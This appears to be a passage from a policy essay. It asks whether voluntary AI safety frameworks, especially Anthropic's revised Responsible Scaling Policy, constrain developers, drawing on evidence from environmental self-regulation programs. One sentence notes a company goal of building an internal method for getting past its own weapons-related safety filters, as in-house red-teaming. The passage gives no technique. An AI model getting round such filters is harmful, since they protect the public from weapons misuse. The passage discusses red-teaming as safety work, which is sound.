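Metal finishers may have cut emissions because EPA had proposed a rule, whether or not they had joined a program. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is that laws in California and New York and a European code now call for leading developers to publish safety frameworks. Most of these developers are therefore likely to publish one, whatever they think of voluntary action.

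Decisions about releasing a model face a weaker threat of federal regulation. In May 2026 President Trump canceled the signing of an order on frontier AI because he disliked the text, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Fortune (2026) reported that the order he later signed describes a voluntary collaboration with developers. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the September accord made self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures, with only a vague reference to future laws. The metal finishers, by contrast, faced a written proposal that named particular chemicals. The law will therefore probably improve what developers publish more than it changes when they release a model.

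### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the oldest of these frameworks, so it gives the longest record of how well such promises last. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) explains the February 2026 rewrite and assesses how the original had worked.

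Anthropic says the policy made it develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This claim deserves some weight because it comes from people who could see the decisions. But they also had reason to think well of their own policy, and a company as worried about these weapons as Anthropic might have built the filters anyway.

The capability thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time the results arrive. Anthropic also concluded that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

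The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to bear the consequences of keeping it, much as the banks' climate alliance closed before most of its members' first targets fell due. A promise to do something difficult in the future can look firm for years because nothing has tested it.

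The old promise was also weaker than many readers thought. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise it would not keep. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). These views are compatible, because the revision may describe Anthropic's intentions more accurately and still give outsiders less reason to rely on its next promise.

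Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, but it replaced some commitments with public goals that are not binding and that it grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, its archive of former goals, records that it met one in October 2026, almost three months early. That goal was to develop an internal method of getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of meeting the goal, so it was probably not a token target. Another goal was easier because it only required the company to launch certain research projects.

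Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models nine months after dropping its promise to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November that the company did this so that safety and security could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training as well. If this had happened a year earlier, many people would have credited the old commitment. The company evidently could pause without one, though its new risk reports may have contributed to the decision.

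Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Williams and Freund had warned that other developers might copy Anthropic's retreat without its new reporting. Competition could also have led each company to the same decision independently.

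### The case against relying on frameworks

Critics argue that a promise with no outside check and no penalty changes little, and that it can make the public think the problem is being dealt with. Wang and colleagues make this argument about the White House pledges. They cite a 2020 review by Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel of research on firms' environmental strategies to support the point that voluntary measures often lack any monitoring. They add that a public commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

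In *Responsible Care & Security Code*, von Knebel applies the record of the chemical industry's voluntary program directly to AI standards. The case study criticizes the program's weak enforcement, notes that member companies could choose their own auditors, and warns of the risks of relaxing regulation in return for voluntary action. The industry association had expelled no members, which von Knebel says could mean either that it didn't enforce the rules or that everyone complied.

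Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, reaches the same conclusion about AI policy. He welcomes the White House's June executive order but says that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute (2026), *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*). A month earlier he had said that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*).

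The environmental studies support part of this argument. They give good reason to doubt that a promise without checks or penalties will produce large improvements, but many were too imprecise to rule out modest ones. They also don't show that voluntary programs usually delay regulation. Von Knebel thinks much of Responsible Care's benefit came indirectly, through company culture and the spread of knowledge. Most of the studies would have missed benefits that also reached non-members.

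### Four replies

**Each developer writes its own framework.** Responsible Care's members shared one badge, which made free riding easy, whereas a developer that breaks its own framework mainly damages its own reputation. This is an advantage, but companies in 33/50 and Climate Challenge also set their own goals, and there is no clear evidence that either program had a large effect. A company that writes its own promise can choose an easy one and change it without anyone's approval, while the chemical association could impose audits on reluctant members.

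**The field is small and closely watched.** Journalists, researchers and former employees follow a dozen developers far more closely than anyone followed thousands of chemical plants. The nuclear industry's record makes it plausible that scrutiny works in a small industry, but its inspectors spent weeks examining each plant. Large banks are also closely watched, yet their climate pledges did not change their lending. Outsiders noticed Anthropic's rewrite immediately and some complained loudly, but the company went ahead. Scrutiny should have more effect on promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a report by a certain date, than on promises about internal security.

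**The harms are rare and extreme.** A catastrophe could ruin a developer, so developers may take more care to prevent one than a plant takes to reduce its routine solvent emissions. The accident studies give this some support, though their estimates are unstable. But a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. If the catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $1 billion a year. If the company would lose $100 billion, the safeguard is worth only $100 million a year to the company, which would save money by doing without it. Rare harms also give little feedback, because a company can neglect a safeguard for years before anything goes wrong.

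**Frameworks may work by shaping later law.** If a framework becomes the model for a law that binds all developers, comparing developers with and without frameworks would miss its main benefit. Anthropic says the principles behind these frameworks helped inform the California and New York laws and the European code, and Williams and Freund call the frameworks a foundation for those rules.

The chemical industry offers a precedent. After the attacks of September 2001, its trade association added a security code to Responsible Care. The code sorted plants into four levels of risk and required each plant to assess its weaknesses. Von Knebel reports that the later federal rules against terrorism at chemical plants used both ideas and kept the association's name for the assessments. The federal rules relied on government inspectors instead of outside auditors, which addressed one of the voluntary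 program's main weaknesses.

The cases support this reply better than the other three, but voluntary programs can also influence the law in ways that work against safety, as the electric utilities' voluntary plan for coal ash may have done. Even where a law copies a voluntary program, legislators might have passed something stricter without the program, or nothing at all. So far, the laws have mostly affected AI developers' publishing and reporting, so it's too early to say that frameworks have led to binding limits on risk.

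### What to expect before there is direct evidence

Without direct evidence, the best guess is that a framework makes a modest difference to cheap or profitable safeguards and rarely changes an expensive decision by itself. Developers with frameworks will probably test and publish more than those without, but most of that difference will come from the kind of company that adopts a framework. The evidence for this last point is fairly strong, because in nearly every environmental program the firms that joined already differed from those that didn't, though not always in the same direction.

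The expectation about expensive decisions is less certain, because no environmental program closely resembles a promise to hold back a company's main product. A reasonable starting point might be a one-in-four chance that a given developer's framework would cause it to delay a profitable release when a model crosses a threshold. That number is a judgment, not an estimate from data, and good evidence should change it substantially.

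Suppose the probability that the framework constrains the developer starts at 25 percent, and internal records then show that the developer delayed a launch because a model crossed a threshold. If such records are six times as likely to turn up when the framework constrains the developer as when it doesn't, the odds rise from 1:3 to 2:1, and the probability rises to 67 percent. A clean audit of the company's paperwork might be only 1.2 times as likely if the framework constrains the developer, which would raise the probability from 25 to about 29 percent. A revision that removes a commitment just before it would apply should lower the probability.
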